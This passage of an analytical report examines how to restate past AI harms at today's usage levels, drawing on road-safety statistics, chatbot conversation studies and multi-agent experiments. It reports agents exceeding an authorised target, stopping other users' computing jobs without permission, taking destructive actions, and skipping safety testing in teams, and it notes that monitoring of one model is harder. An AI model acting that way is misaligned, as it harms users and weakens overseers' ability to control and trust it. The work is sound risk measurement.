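Abraham and colleagues had no count of attempts, so they measured the availability of deepfake software as a substitute. They took eight popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and counted their stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. They halved each star's weight every two years, so 10,000 stars from two years ago count as 5,000 today.

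They compared this measure with 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database between March 2017 and September 2025, and adjusted for how often people searched Google for "deepfake". The adjusted signal rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, whereas raw incident counts did not surge until 2023. The timing of the rise held up when the weight given to stars decayed faster and when other settings changed.

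Those checks don't show that stars track the number of deepfakes. A programmer may star a project and never use it, and a criminal can make thousands of fakes with a commercial service that has no stars. The number of fakes can also grow without new stars once the software exists. Abraham and colleagues accept that their result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk per deepfake.

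Even the label for the period since 2022 is a judgement. Under their standard rules it was "endemic and mitigated", meaning that harm continues but something is containing it. They changed this to "endemic and unmitigated" because they had found no outside measure that had lastingly reduced the risk. The same numbers can therefore support opposite conclusions about whether deepfakes are under control.

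### Wrongful arrests from facial recognition

Police departments know when a facial recognition match has led to an arrest, so they could count these arrests to provide a proper denominator. But nobody collects these figures nationally. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the American Civil Liberties Union documented two wrongful arrests a year in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and ten in total up to 2024. These are only the cases that reached the courts or the press.

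The best available count of searches covers seven federal agencies, which ran about 60,000 up to April 2023, but state and local forces do most of the searching. Dividing the ten wrongful arrests by 60,000 would give one in 6,000, which is meaningless because the arrests and the searches come from different police forces. Most searches also don't end in an arrest.

As a fallback, Mengesha and colleagues measured use by the share of cities whose police use the technology. The share was 20 per cent in a 2020 sample of 268 cities, and they extrapolated it to 27 per cent in 2024, with a range of 20 to 41 per cent. Each city counts once however many searches its police run, so this measure misses growth within cities. Police searches with one commercial service doubled in about a year. They concluded that use was rising and that nobody could tell whether wrongful arrests per use were rising or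 falling.

### Rates from real conversations

AI companies can do better because they hold the conversations themselves. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and McCain of Anthropic and their colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, moral judgements that weren't their own, or decisions that went against their values.

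One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, over 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. The filter kept almost 90 per cent of the relevant conversations.

Sharma and colleagues counted the potential for harm separately from signs that harm had occurred. For example, a chatbot that confirms a user's belief in a government plot could distort the user's view of reality. If the user then acts on that belief, the distortion has happened. The table also includes OpenAI's estimates of how many people show signs of a crisis, which measure exposure rather than harm.

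| What the researchers counted | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality | Claude conversation | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user's view of reality was distorted | Claude conversation | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user acted against their own values | Claude conversation | 0.018% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Weekly ChatGPT user | 0.15% |
| Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | ChatGPT message | 0.05% |
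| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Weekly ChatGPT user | 0.07% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT message | 0.01% |

The two rates of actual distortion come closest to the harm rate needed to restate past incidents at present scale. At a rate of 0.048 per cent, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would distort about 48,000 users' views of reality daily, if each conversation had a different user. The true rate is probably higher, because many people who act on bad advice never return to the chat to mention it. It may also differ for other chatbots, because their models and users differ from Claude's.

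Rates varied widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development. The overall rate can therefore change when people talk about different topics, just as a robotaxi company's crash rate can change when its cars drive in different places.

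One week's data can't show a trend, so Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, especially after May 2025. This rise contrasts with the 80 per cent fall in the index of incidents per use, but the two measure different things, and people who leave feedback may not be typical. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that users may have changed, for example by trusting AI more.

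Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. People seldom complain about a conversation they enjoyed, so a record based on complaints and lawsuits would miss much of this harm.

### Rates for agents

Published rates for agents mostly come from simulations or from companies' own staff. In June 2026, OpenAI described a method for predicting how often a new model will misbehave after launch, according to AI Brief (2026). OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations with identifying details removed and found that its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If it predicted a rate of 10 per 100,000, the actual rate would often fall between about 7 and 15. It also tried the method on 120,000 internal runs of coding agents, with simulated tools in place of live systems.

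In tests that imitated web browsing and office work, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take potentially destructive actions, such as losing data or making unauthorised transactions. The company now also automatically monitors all of Astra's tool use for customers, which could eventually provide a rate of such actions in real use. But OpenAI reports that Astra's behaviour is harder to monitor than Sol's, so the monitoring may miss more problems.

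Tests of a single known failure can make an improvement look complete. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. This drop is a poor guide to the change in overall harm, because a company can fix a known failure almost completely while other failures become only somewhat rarer. If the test had 100 runs, zero failures would still allow a true rate of up to 3 per cent, by the same 3/n rule that applies to crash-free miles.

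The largest sample comes from OpenAI, which monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, and none outside deliberate tests set off the highest level. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, that is at most one moderate alert per 20,000 runs. Many of those alerts came from staff deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work was lower. But OpenAI's engineers may supervise their agents more closely than customers do, and an alert does not necessarily mean that any harm occurred.

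Losses can also rise even as bad actions become rarer. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of Anthropic's safety assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that destructive actions were unusually rare but had more dramatic consequences. If an agent made half as many destructive mistakes and each caused three times the loss, its expected losses per task would rise by 50 per cent (0.5 × 3 = 1.5).

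## Do losses grow in proportion to use?

Multiplying a past loss by the growth factor g assumes strict proportion: ten times as many conversations do ten times as much harm. A more general formula lets harm grow faster or slower than use:

harm = k × exposure^β

Here k is a constant and β is the exposure elasticity, the percentage change in harm that accompanies a 1 per cent change in exposure. If severity has not changed, a past year's losses become:

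restated loss = past loss × g^β

If use has grown tenfold, $1 million of losses becomes $3.2 million when β is 0.5, $10 million when β is 1 and $16 million when β is 1.2. A β between 0 and 1 means total harm rises with use but harm per unit of use falls.

A given β implies that the harm rate changes by a factor of g^(β − 1). In the example with a β of 0.5, the rate falls to 0.32 of its old level, and 10 × 0.32 gives the same 3.2. An analyst who multiplied by g^β and then by a measured fall in the harm rate would count that fall twice.

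### Why harm might outpace use or lag behind it

β is lower when one fix protects every user. Suppose a chatbot has a fault that harms one person per million conversations, and the company repairs it for everybody after 50 people have been harmed. The repair comes after five days if there are 10 million conversations a day and after half a day if there are 100 million, but 50 people are harmed either way. For this fault β is zero, because heavier use only makes the repair come sooner.

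Users also learn from incidents. A lawyer who has read about colleagues being fined for citing invented cases will probably check the next brief more carefully. β also depends on the order in which people adopt different uses. If the riskiest uses came first, later ones add a lot of exposure but little harm, which lowers β. It rises when riskier uses come later, as when firms start by drafting emails and only later let agents pay suppliers. The growing share of agent tools that can change files or move money suggests that the riskier uses of agents are coming later.

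Attackers can push β above 1, because a popular system is worth more effort to break. A trick that works on one customer's agent may work on all the others, so doubling the number of customers could attract more attacks on each.

Interaction among agents has a similar effect. Ten agents form 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2) and 20 agents form 190. If each pair has the same chance of a harmful clash, doubling the number of agents from 10 to 20 multiplies the expected number of clashes by 4.2, which makes β about 2. Several of these effects can occur at once, so we need data to tell whether β is above or below 1.

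### Road deaths and the number of vehicles

Road-safety researchers have argued about this question since the 1940s. Smeed (1949), in *Some statistical aspects of road safety research*, compared accident rates in different countries. Countries with more vehicles per person tended to have fewer deaths per vehicle. The formula now known as Smeed's law is:

deaths = 0.0003 × (vehicles × population²)^(1/3)

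For a fixed population, β is therefore one third. Doubling the number of vehicles raises deaths by 26 per cent and lowers deaths per vehicle by 37 per cent.

*Population and registered vehicle data vs road deaths* argues that Smeed's law does not predict the deaths in Smeed's own data with any overall accuracy. It also warns that plotting deaths per vehicle against vehicles per person can produce a spurious correlation, because the number of vehicles appears in both ratios. Suppose several countries of equal population each had 1,000 road deaths a year. A country with 1 million vehicles would have one death per 1,000 vehicles, and a country with 10 million would have one per 10,000. The chart would show deaths per vehicle falling steeply as vehicles per person rose, even if the number of vehicles had no effect on deaths.

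A chart of AI incidents per use against total use has the same weakness. Overestimating use makes the weakness worse, because the error raises the figure for total use and lowers the figure for incidents per use at the same time.

Curved relationships also make rates hard to interpret. Qin (2004) cites a 1995 argument by the road-safety researcher Ezra Hauer that crash rates are useful only when crashes rise in a straight line with exposure. For example, if a road has 1,000 vehicles a day, four crashes a year and a β of 0.5, the curve predicts eight crashes when traffic quadruples. Crashes per 1,000 daily vehicles would then fall from 4 to 2, although nobody had improved the road. If ten crashes happened instead, the rate would still fall, to 2.5, although the road had become more dangerous than its curve predicts. Qin, Ivan and colleagues conclude in *Hierarchical Bayesian Estimation of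 Safety Performance Functions for Two-Lane Highways* that a simple crash rate is unsuitable for comparing sites with different traffic volumes. By the same reasoning, a falling rate of AI incidents per use does not by itself show that the systems became safer.

Even with good counts, β depends on how researchers fit the curve. The US Federal Highway Administration fitted two mathematically equivalent models to crashes at junctions with traffic lights in Washtenaw County, Michigan. For one of the two traffic flows at each junction, β was 0.35 when the agency fitted a straight line to the logarithms and 0.74 when it fitted the curve directly. A tenfold increase in that flow would multiply crashes by 2.2 under the first model and by 5.5 under the second.

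### Safety in numbers

Jacobsen (2003), in *Safety in numbers*, challenged the common assumption that twice as much cycling means twice as many collisions. Under the rule that came out of this work, a town that doubles its cycling should expect about 32 per cent more injuries, so each cyclist's risk falls to 66 per cent of what it was. Robinson (2005), in *Safety in numbers in Australia*, writes the rule this way: injuries per amount of cycling vary with the amount of cycling to the power −0.6. Total injuries therefore vary with the amount of cycling to the power 0.4, so β is 0.4.

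A common explanation for cyclists' safety in numbers is that drivers take more care where they are used to seeing cyclists. But safe streets also attract people to cycling, so the causation could run the other way. *A Transport Policy Whose Injury Impacts May Go Unnoticed* cites a review in which studies consistently found safety in numbers, but adds that researchers understand the mechanisms too poorly to call the relationship causal. Reliable AI products similarly attract customers, so a low harm rate may be a cause of heavy use as well as a result.

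Most early studies compared different places at a single point in time. *Contextualising Safety in Numbers* (Aldred, Goel and colleagues, 2017) also followed 202 areas of Britain through the 1991, 2001 and 2011 censuses. It compared the number of people who cycled to work with police counts of cyclists killed or seriously injured.

Where cycling grew, serious injuries tended to grow more slowly. The elasticity of injuries with respect to cycling (β) was 0.33 from 1991 to 2001 and 0.79 from 2001 to 2011. The margin of error for the later value (0.50 to 1.08) includes 1, at which injuries grow in proportion to cycling. If cycling doubled in an area, the earlier value implies 26 per cent more serious injuries and the later one 73 per cent more. A planner who relied on the first decade's elasticity would probably have underestimated injuries in the second.

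Comparing areas at a single date shows the same weakening. The paper's text gives β as 0.44, 0.53 and 0.60 for the three census years, while its table gives 0.48, 0.68 and 0.75. Both sets stay below 1 and rise over time.

### Three estimates for AI

Two totals for harm and two for exposure are enough to calculate an elasticity:

β = ln(growth in harm) ÷ ln(growth in exposure)

The table applies this to Trout and colleagues' incident index and to the two estimates by Mengesha and colleagues that cover both harm and exposure.

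| Harm | Years | Growth in exposure | Growth in harm | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents involving generative or frontier AI | 2023 to 2025 | 19.26 | 3.77 | 0.45 |
| Crashes of self-driving cars | 2024 to 2025 | 3.28 | 1.90 | 0.54 |
| Chatbots' poor replies about self-harm | 2024 to 2025 | 3 | 1.67 | 0.46 |

The closeness of the three values is only weak evidence for a general rule. If Mengesha and colleagues had assumed a constant 60 per cent share of poor replies, the β for self-harm would have been exactly 1. For self-driving cars, β ranges from 0.46 to 0.85 under the other mileage assumptions tried earlier.

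The figure for generative AI is just as sensitive to the choice of data. Trout and colleagues also plotted individual series against each other. Entries in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025 while enterprise spending on access to models grew 25-fold, which gives a β of about 0.24. Lawsuits roughly tripled over the same period, for a β of 0.34. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT's messages grew 5.8-fold, which gives a β of 0.93.

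These differences in β matter more as g grows, so they matter most for agents, whose use has probably grown fastest. ChatGPT's weekly users have increased 12-fold since November 2023. A $1 million loss from then becomes $1.8 million with a β of 0.24, $3.1 million with 0.45 and $10 million with 0.93. If agent actions have grown 100-fold (an invented figure), a $1 million loss becomes $3 million, $8 million and $72 million with the same elasticities.

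### Why two dates cannot separate scale from time

AI systems have improved while their use has grown. A β calculated from two dates therefore mixes the effect of more use with the effect of better technology, better laws and anything else that changed in between. With both effects written out, the relationship is:

growth in harm = g^β × (yearly change in harm at constant use)^years

Two dates supply one equation for two unknowns. The self-driving figures fit every row of this table equally well.

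| β | Growth in crashes from extra driving alone | Yearly improvement needed to match the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 1.90 | None |
| 0.8 | 2.59 | 27% |
| 1 | 3.28 | 42% |
| 1.2 | 4.16 | 54% |

Calculating β from only two dates can give a badly wrong result when risk changes for reasons other than use. Between 1991 and 2001, the number of cycle commuters in Britain fell by 4 per cent and serious injuries to cyclists fell by 38 per cent. Roads became safer for everyone during that decade, with similar falls in risk for pedestrians and people in motor vehicles. If we calculate β from the two dates alone, we attribute the whole fall in injuries to the fall in cycling and get about 12 (ln 0.618 ÷ ln 0.961), which would mean that a 1 per cent drop in cycling prevented 12 per cent of injuries.

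From 2001 to 2011, commuter cycling rose nationally by 14 per cent and injuries by 18 per cent, for a β of 1.28. When Aldred and colleagues compared areas with each other over the same years, they got a β of 0.79, which means that areas with more cycling tended to have fewer injuries per cyclist. The two figures differ partly because cycling grew in the more dangerous places. Areas where cycling's share of commuting rose had started with 31 per cent more serious injuries per cycle commuter than the rest.

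Smeed's law has a similar problem. Science Serving Society, a site that hosts the book *Traffic Safety* (2004), notes that deaths per vehicle generally decline by about 5 per cent a year. Suppose deaths were proportional to the number of vehicles at any given time, but the risk per vehicle fell by 5 per cent a year. If the number of vehicles doubled in 20 years, deaths would fall by 28 per cent (2 × 0.95²⁰ = 0.72). Calculating β from the first and last years alone would give −0.48, which wrongly implies that more traffic reduces deaths.

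An analyst restating 2024's crashes at 2025's mileage can ignore whether scale or time explains the pattern, because every row of the table gives 1.9 times as many crashes. The explanation matters when the analyst applies β to another period. Suppose mileage grew 3.28-fold again, but in six months instead of a year. Crashes would again grow 1.9-fold if scale explains the whole pattern, but 2.5-fold (3.28 × √0.58) if time explains it, because only half a year's improvement would have happened.

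Comparing areas, as Aldred and colleagues did, may help separate the effect of use from the effect of other changes over time. A national change, such as better brakes, affects every area, so the differences between areas where use grew quickly and areas where it grew slowly give a better estimate of the effect of use. AI companies could compare customers or countries that used the same version of a model during the same months but whose use grew at different rates. They would still need to check that the customers whose use grew faster didn't also do riskier work.

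### Failures too rare to appear in tests

An elasticity cannot be used to estimate losses from a failure that nobody has seen yet, because a recorded loss of zero multiplied by any factor is zero. If a chatbot gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10 million conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has a 0.01 per cent chance of producing it. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such answers daily.

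Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such failures from small tests. A model's reply to the same query varies from one attempt to the next, so a query that it refuses 999 times may still get a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues therefore measured the probability that each query gets a bad answer, which they call its elicitation probability. Their forecast takes four steps:

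1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, for each query in a test set of perhaps 1,000.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of how rare such a query is, such as one in 100 or one in 1,000.
4. Extend the line to one query in 100,000, and convert the score there back to a probability.

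The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. The highest values drawn from many different distributions follow one of a few standard patterns. In one of these patterns, the Gumbel distribution, these scores lie close to a line.

For example, suppose the chance of a bad answer is 0.1 per cent for the worst query in 100 and 1 per cent for the worst in 1,000. On the line, the magnitude of ln p then shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries. The chance would be 4.6 per cent for the worst query in 10,000 and 13 per cent for the worst in 100,000. A tester who saw only the first 1,000 queries might think the model almost always refused.

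Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 computer-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 per cent of the time. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, the figure was 72 per cent.

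The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical queries. They were too low in 34 per cent of cases, against 72 per cent for the simpler method. Low forecasts are worse for safety than high ones because they may lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

Most of these tests used an easily computed proxy, the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. A smaller test counted any reply containing a substance's key ingredient or term, and its average error was only about 1.5-fold. Another test covered 100,000 sets of instructions that a business might give a model, such as telling it to act as a health assistant. Forecasts of how likely the model was to choose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer were off by an average of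 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. These were multiple-choice questions, so the model might act differently in real work.

The method isolates the effect of scale by keeping the model and the kind of query the same. The expected number of bad answers then rises in proportion to use, so β is 1. The chance of at least one bad answer also rises with use, but not in proportion. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. With ten times as many queries, at least one is almost certain.

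Real use is harder to forecast. Jones and colleagues tested increases of at most a thousandfold, while popular services handle billions of queries a day. Attackers also change their queries when a model refuses, and customers find new uses for a more capable model. Either change could produce queries outside the test set's range.

### How fast the largest loss grows

How much the record loss grows as incidents multiply depends on the tail of the loss distribution, meaning its rare, very large losses. For many kinds of disaster, the chance that a loss exceeds some large amount x falls roughly as x^(−α), where α is the tail index. Very large losses are more common when α is lower. Losses ten times as large are 100 times as rare if α is 2, ten times as rare if α is 1, and only about six times as rare if α is 0.8.

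Among N losses, the largest is typically about the size that one loss in N exceeds. Setting x^(−α) equal to 1/N gives:

largest loss ≈ N^(1/α)

The table shows how much the largest loss would grow if incidents rose 3.77-fold, as in Trout and colleagues' index, or 19.26-fold, in proportion to use. Each loss is a multiple of a smaller reference loss, which cancels out when we compare two dates.

| Tail index α | Incidents up 3.77-fold | Incidents up 19.26-fold |
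|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 40 |

With an α of 0.8, the record loss would rise from $10 million to about $53 million, even though incidents per unit of use had fallen by 80 per cent. Trout and colleagues caution that their falling ratio does not show how losses are distributed.

These values of α are only illustrations, because the public databases contain too few loss figures to estimate α for AI. The formula assumes that the tail keeps its shape and that losses happen independently. The second assumption is wrong when many customers share one provider.

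Whether α is just above or just below 1 matters to anyone who relies on averages. Above 1, the average loss eventually settles down as the record grows. At 1 or below, the average has no limit in theory, because each new record loss is large enough to pull it up again. Real losses have a ceiling, such as the total value of the assets an agent controls, but that ceiling may be far above any loss in the record.

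### Are agents riskier in groups?

If agents affect one another, the harm from a million actions may depend on how many agents took them. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model.

One job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less, but the data made it impossible to do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's, or about 17 more missed patients out of the 28 with sepsis in the test records (0.59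 × 28). The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1.

Better models did not always have a wider gap between team and single agent. On a task to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, the Mythos Preview team did only 3 points worse than the single agent, while the other models' teams did 12 to 17 points worse. An analyst therefore couldn't apply the effect of team size on one task to another.

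Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each group member to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often, and tried to fix the harm less often when they found it. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

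The teams did better when one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole system and the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone. This combination brought the sepsis results back into the single agent's range. A group chat and mutual reviews did not work reliably. Team size therefore matters less when the team is well organised, so β for agents could change as companies learn to manage them.

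Agents that work for different people can also share resources poorly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested groups in which each agent served its own user but all drew on one resource. In one setting, agents for 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, teams of agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent when one agent served everybody. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 per cent.

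As teams grew from four to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. On average, about 2.6 agents acted in a team of four and 1.6 in a team of 16. If exposure were measured by the number of agents, it would quadruple even though fewer agents acted. Teams of different sizes faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop.

Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher overall, so it would have looked like an improvement if judged by total output. This is one way that adding agents creates a new kind of harm, since a lone user's agent has no other users' jobs to stop.

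Better rules also helped when agents arranged group meals and trips. Many failures happened because an agent placed the order before reading another agent's message. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the user's request in 73 per cent of those cases, compared with 46 per cent when the cases were rerun without the check.

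Agents can also slow each other down without communicating, because they reason in similar ways. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When the researchers added a sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone.

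In mixed groups, traffic became more uneven as the share of agents rose. With 15 agents and five people, journeys averaged 80 minutes for the agents and 44 for the people. Each agent's delay therefore depended on how many others were reasoning the same way, and a harm rate measured on one agent would not include this effect.

Making agents less alike can reduce the problem. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports tests in which groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running on the model Sol completed an average of 6 jobs with no extra information, 5.1 when all nine agents received the same number, and 7.25 when each received a different number.

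## Are past AI losses a lower bound on present risk?

The record of AI failures is incomplete, and much of it dates from years when fewer people used AI. It therefore seems safe to assume that present risk is at least as large as past losses. The argument runs as follows:

1. Public records miss many losses.
2. AI use has multiplied, while the indices that usually adjust past losses, such as inflation, wealth and gross domestic product (GDP), grow by a few per cent a year.
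3. Published usage figures come out late, and they omit AI that companies run internally or build into other products.
4. So even adjusted past losses understate present risk.

Different researchers have stated parts of this argument. Trout and colleagues call the AI Incident Database "a known floor" on the number of incidents. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It calls these counts "severe underestimates", partly because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about incidents.

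Mengesha and colleagues explain how losses fail to reach an incident database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The database must then find the report and accept it as relevant. If each of these six steps kept 70 per cent of cases (an invented figure), the database would contain about 12 per cent of them (0.7⁶ = 0.118).

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone could report. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot analyse incident reports that developers keep internal. The cost of a public incident may also be undisclosed. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with companies' financial filings, but could not determine whether an incident missing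 from the filings had cost the company nothing or had a cost that the company did not disclose.

Scaling a past AI loss by use can give a much larger figure than scaling it by GDP. Trout and colleagues' usage index grew 19.26-fold from 2023 to 2025, or about 4.4-fold a year (√19.26). In a separate calculation, they assume that American GDP would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI. A $1 million loss from 2023 becomes $1.04 million in 2025 if we scale it by that GDP growth and $19.3 million if we scale it by use. Munich Re, a reinsurer, describes GDP as the established yardstick for restating losses from natural disasters. GDP suits those losses because the value of the buildings in a flood's path tends to rise with the economy, but AI use can grow much faster.

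Trout and colleagues' spending figures omit companies' in-house models, and Santoro notes that an AI system can be active during a hospital visit without the clinician knowing. But such omissions make the growth factor g too low only if the missing use grew faster than the measured use. Suppose measured use grew from 10 units to 100, for a g of 10. If missing use grew from 5 units to 50, the true g is also 10. If it grew from 5 to 150, the true g is 16.7 (250 ÷ 15). If it grew only from 5 to 10, the true g is 7.3 (110 ÷ 15). Use of agents inside companies has probably grown faster than the number of chatbot users, so a g based on chatbot users is likely too low for those agents.

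### How quickly a usage figure goes out of date

Delay has a more predictable effect, because an old figure is always too low when use is growing:

present use ÷ published use = (yearly growth)^(age of the figure in years)

The table compares the growth rate of Trout and colleagues' index with a rate of 1.5 a year, which is close to the recent growth in ChatGPT's weekly users.

| Age of the usage figure | Too low by, if use grows 4.4-fold a year | Too low by, if use grows 1.5-fold a year |
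|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 2.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 4.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 18 months | 9.2 times | 1.8 times |

When use is growing, a yearly average is already out of date by the end of the year. If use grows 4.4-fold at a steady rate over a calendar year, use on 31 December is 1.9 times that year's average. If growth continues at the same rate, use at the end of the following April is 3.1 times that average.

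These corrections assume that growth has continued at the same rate, and the 4.4 comes from an index that stops in 2025. The restated loss is too low by the same factor as the usage figure only if harm grows in proportion to use. With an elasticity (β) of 0.45, a usage figure that is too low by a factor of 2.1 makes the restated loss too low by a factor of only 1.4 (2.1^0.45).

### What the losses are supposed to be a lower bound on

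The argument's conclusion is ambiguous, because "past losses are a lower bound" could mean any of these:

- Recorded losses are a lower bound on what people actually lost in the same year.
- Past losses, left unscaled, are a lower bound on the loss to expect in a year today.
- Past losses multiplied by g are a lower bound on the loss to expect in a year today.

The claim about the same year is nearly true by definition. Mengesha and colleagues call incident databases a "hard lower bound" on harm, because the true total can't be smaller than the recorded part. Their method discards any estimate below the recorded number.

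Past losses give a lower bound on present risk only if the recorded harms are real and counted once. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms, and a sum that a plaintiff demands in a lawsuit is not yet a loss. One entry can also describe a whole population of users and add thousands of estimated cases. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures of AI agents, can undercount because it gives a whole malware campaign one record, however many victims it had. Mengesha and colleagues think harms are so underreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. For financial losses, counting only confirmed payments and costs would be safer.

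The two claims about today depend on what has happened to the systems since. With r for the change in the harm rate and s for the change in severity, the formula for restating a loss becomes:

expected loss today = expected past loss × g × r × s

Unscaled past losses are a lower bound on today's expected loss if g × r × s is at least 1. Past losses multiplied by g are a lower bound only if r × s is at least 1, because g × r × s must then be at least g.

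Growth in use therefore does not support treating the scaled figure as a lower bound. If use has grown 100-fold and harm per use has halved with no change in severity, today's expected loss is 50 times the past one. The unscaled loss is far below today's expected loss, but the loss multiplied by g is twice as high. When use has grown and severity has not changed, the unscaled figure is a lower bound only if the elasticity β is at least 0, and the scaled figure only if β is at least 1.

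### Applying the tests to the published figures

The values of g and r for three kinds of harm come from Trout and colleagues' index and Mengesha and colleagues' two estimates. The table sets s to 1, which assumes that average severity did not change. It also shows how much average severity would have had to rise for the scaled figure to be a lower bound.

| Harm | g | r | g × r | Rise in severity needed for the scaled figure (1 ÷ r) |
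|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative and frontier AI incidents, 2023 to 2025 | 19.26 | 0.196 | 3.8 | 5.1 times |
| Self-driving car crashes, 2024 to 2025 | 3.28 | 0.58 | 1.9 | 1.7 times |
| Chatbots' poor replies about self-harm, 2024 to 2025 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.7 | 1.8 times |

In all three cases g × r is above 1, so the earlier year's losses are a lower bound on the later year's if average severity held steady. They would still be a lower bound if average severity had fallen by up to 73 per cent for generative AI, 47 per cent for self-driving cars and 40 per cent for the self-harm replies.

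The scaled figure fails as a lower bound in all three cases because r is below 1. Inflation can't make up the difference, because at 3 per cent a year it raises the cost of the same failure by only 6 per cent in two years. The largest claims against AI companies have grown much more than fivefold, but nobody has measured the trend in the average loss. For self-driving cars, a 1.7-fold rise in severity looks unlikely, since Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to set off an airbag has fallen by about half.

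For generative AI, the size of the shortfall depends heavily on the choice of data. If we compare OpenAI's moderation figures with ChatGPT's messages, r is 0.88, and severity would need to rise by a factor of only 1.14 to offset the shortfall. With r so close to 1, the scaled figure could well be a lower bound on the later year's losses. All three comparisons stop in 2025, so applying them to today's losses assumes that any fall in harm per use and severity since then has not outweighed the growth in use.

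Scaling up a past loss can overstate what a similar event would cost now. After severe floods in Europe in 2002, governments and others spent heavily on protection. Munich Re reports that floods of a similar scale in 2013 cost significantly less than the 2002 loss restated at 2013 values. Munich Re's restatement had allowed for growth in the value of property but not for better defences. Multiplying an AI loss by g likewise doesn't account for any safeguards developers have added since.

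### Can missing records rescue the scaled figure?

The tests so far compare actual past losses with actual present losses, but an analyst usually has only the recorded part of past losses. If a record contains a share c of past losses, recorded losses multiplied by g are a lower bound on today's actual expected loss when r × s is at least c. This condition is easier to meet than the one for actual past losses, because the gaps in the record offset some of the fall in the harm rate.

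On Trout and colleagues' figures, and assuming unchanged severity, the scaled record would be a lower bound on present risk if the original record contained less than 19.6 per cent of the losses from 2023. That is plausible for some harms. Mengesha and colleagues cite American research in which only 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a local organisation that handles consumer complaints. At that rate, there would be about 20 victims for each one on record.

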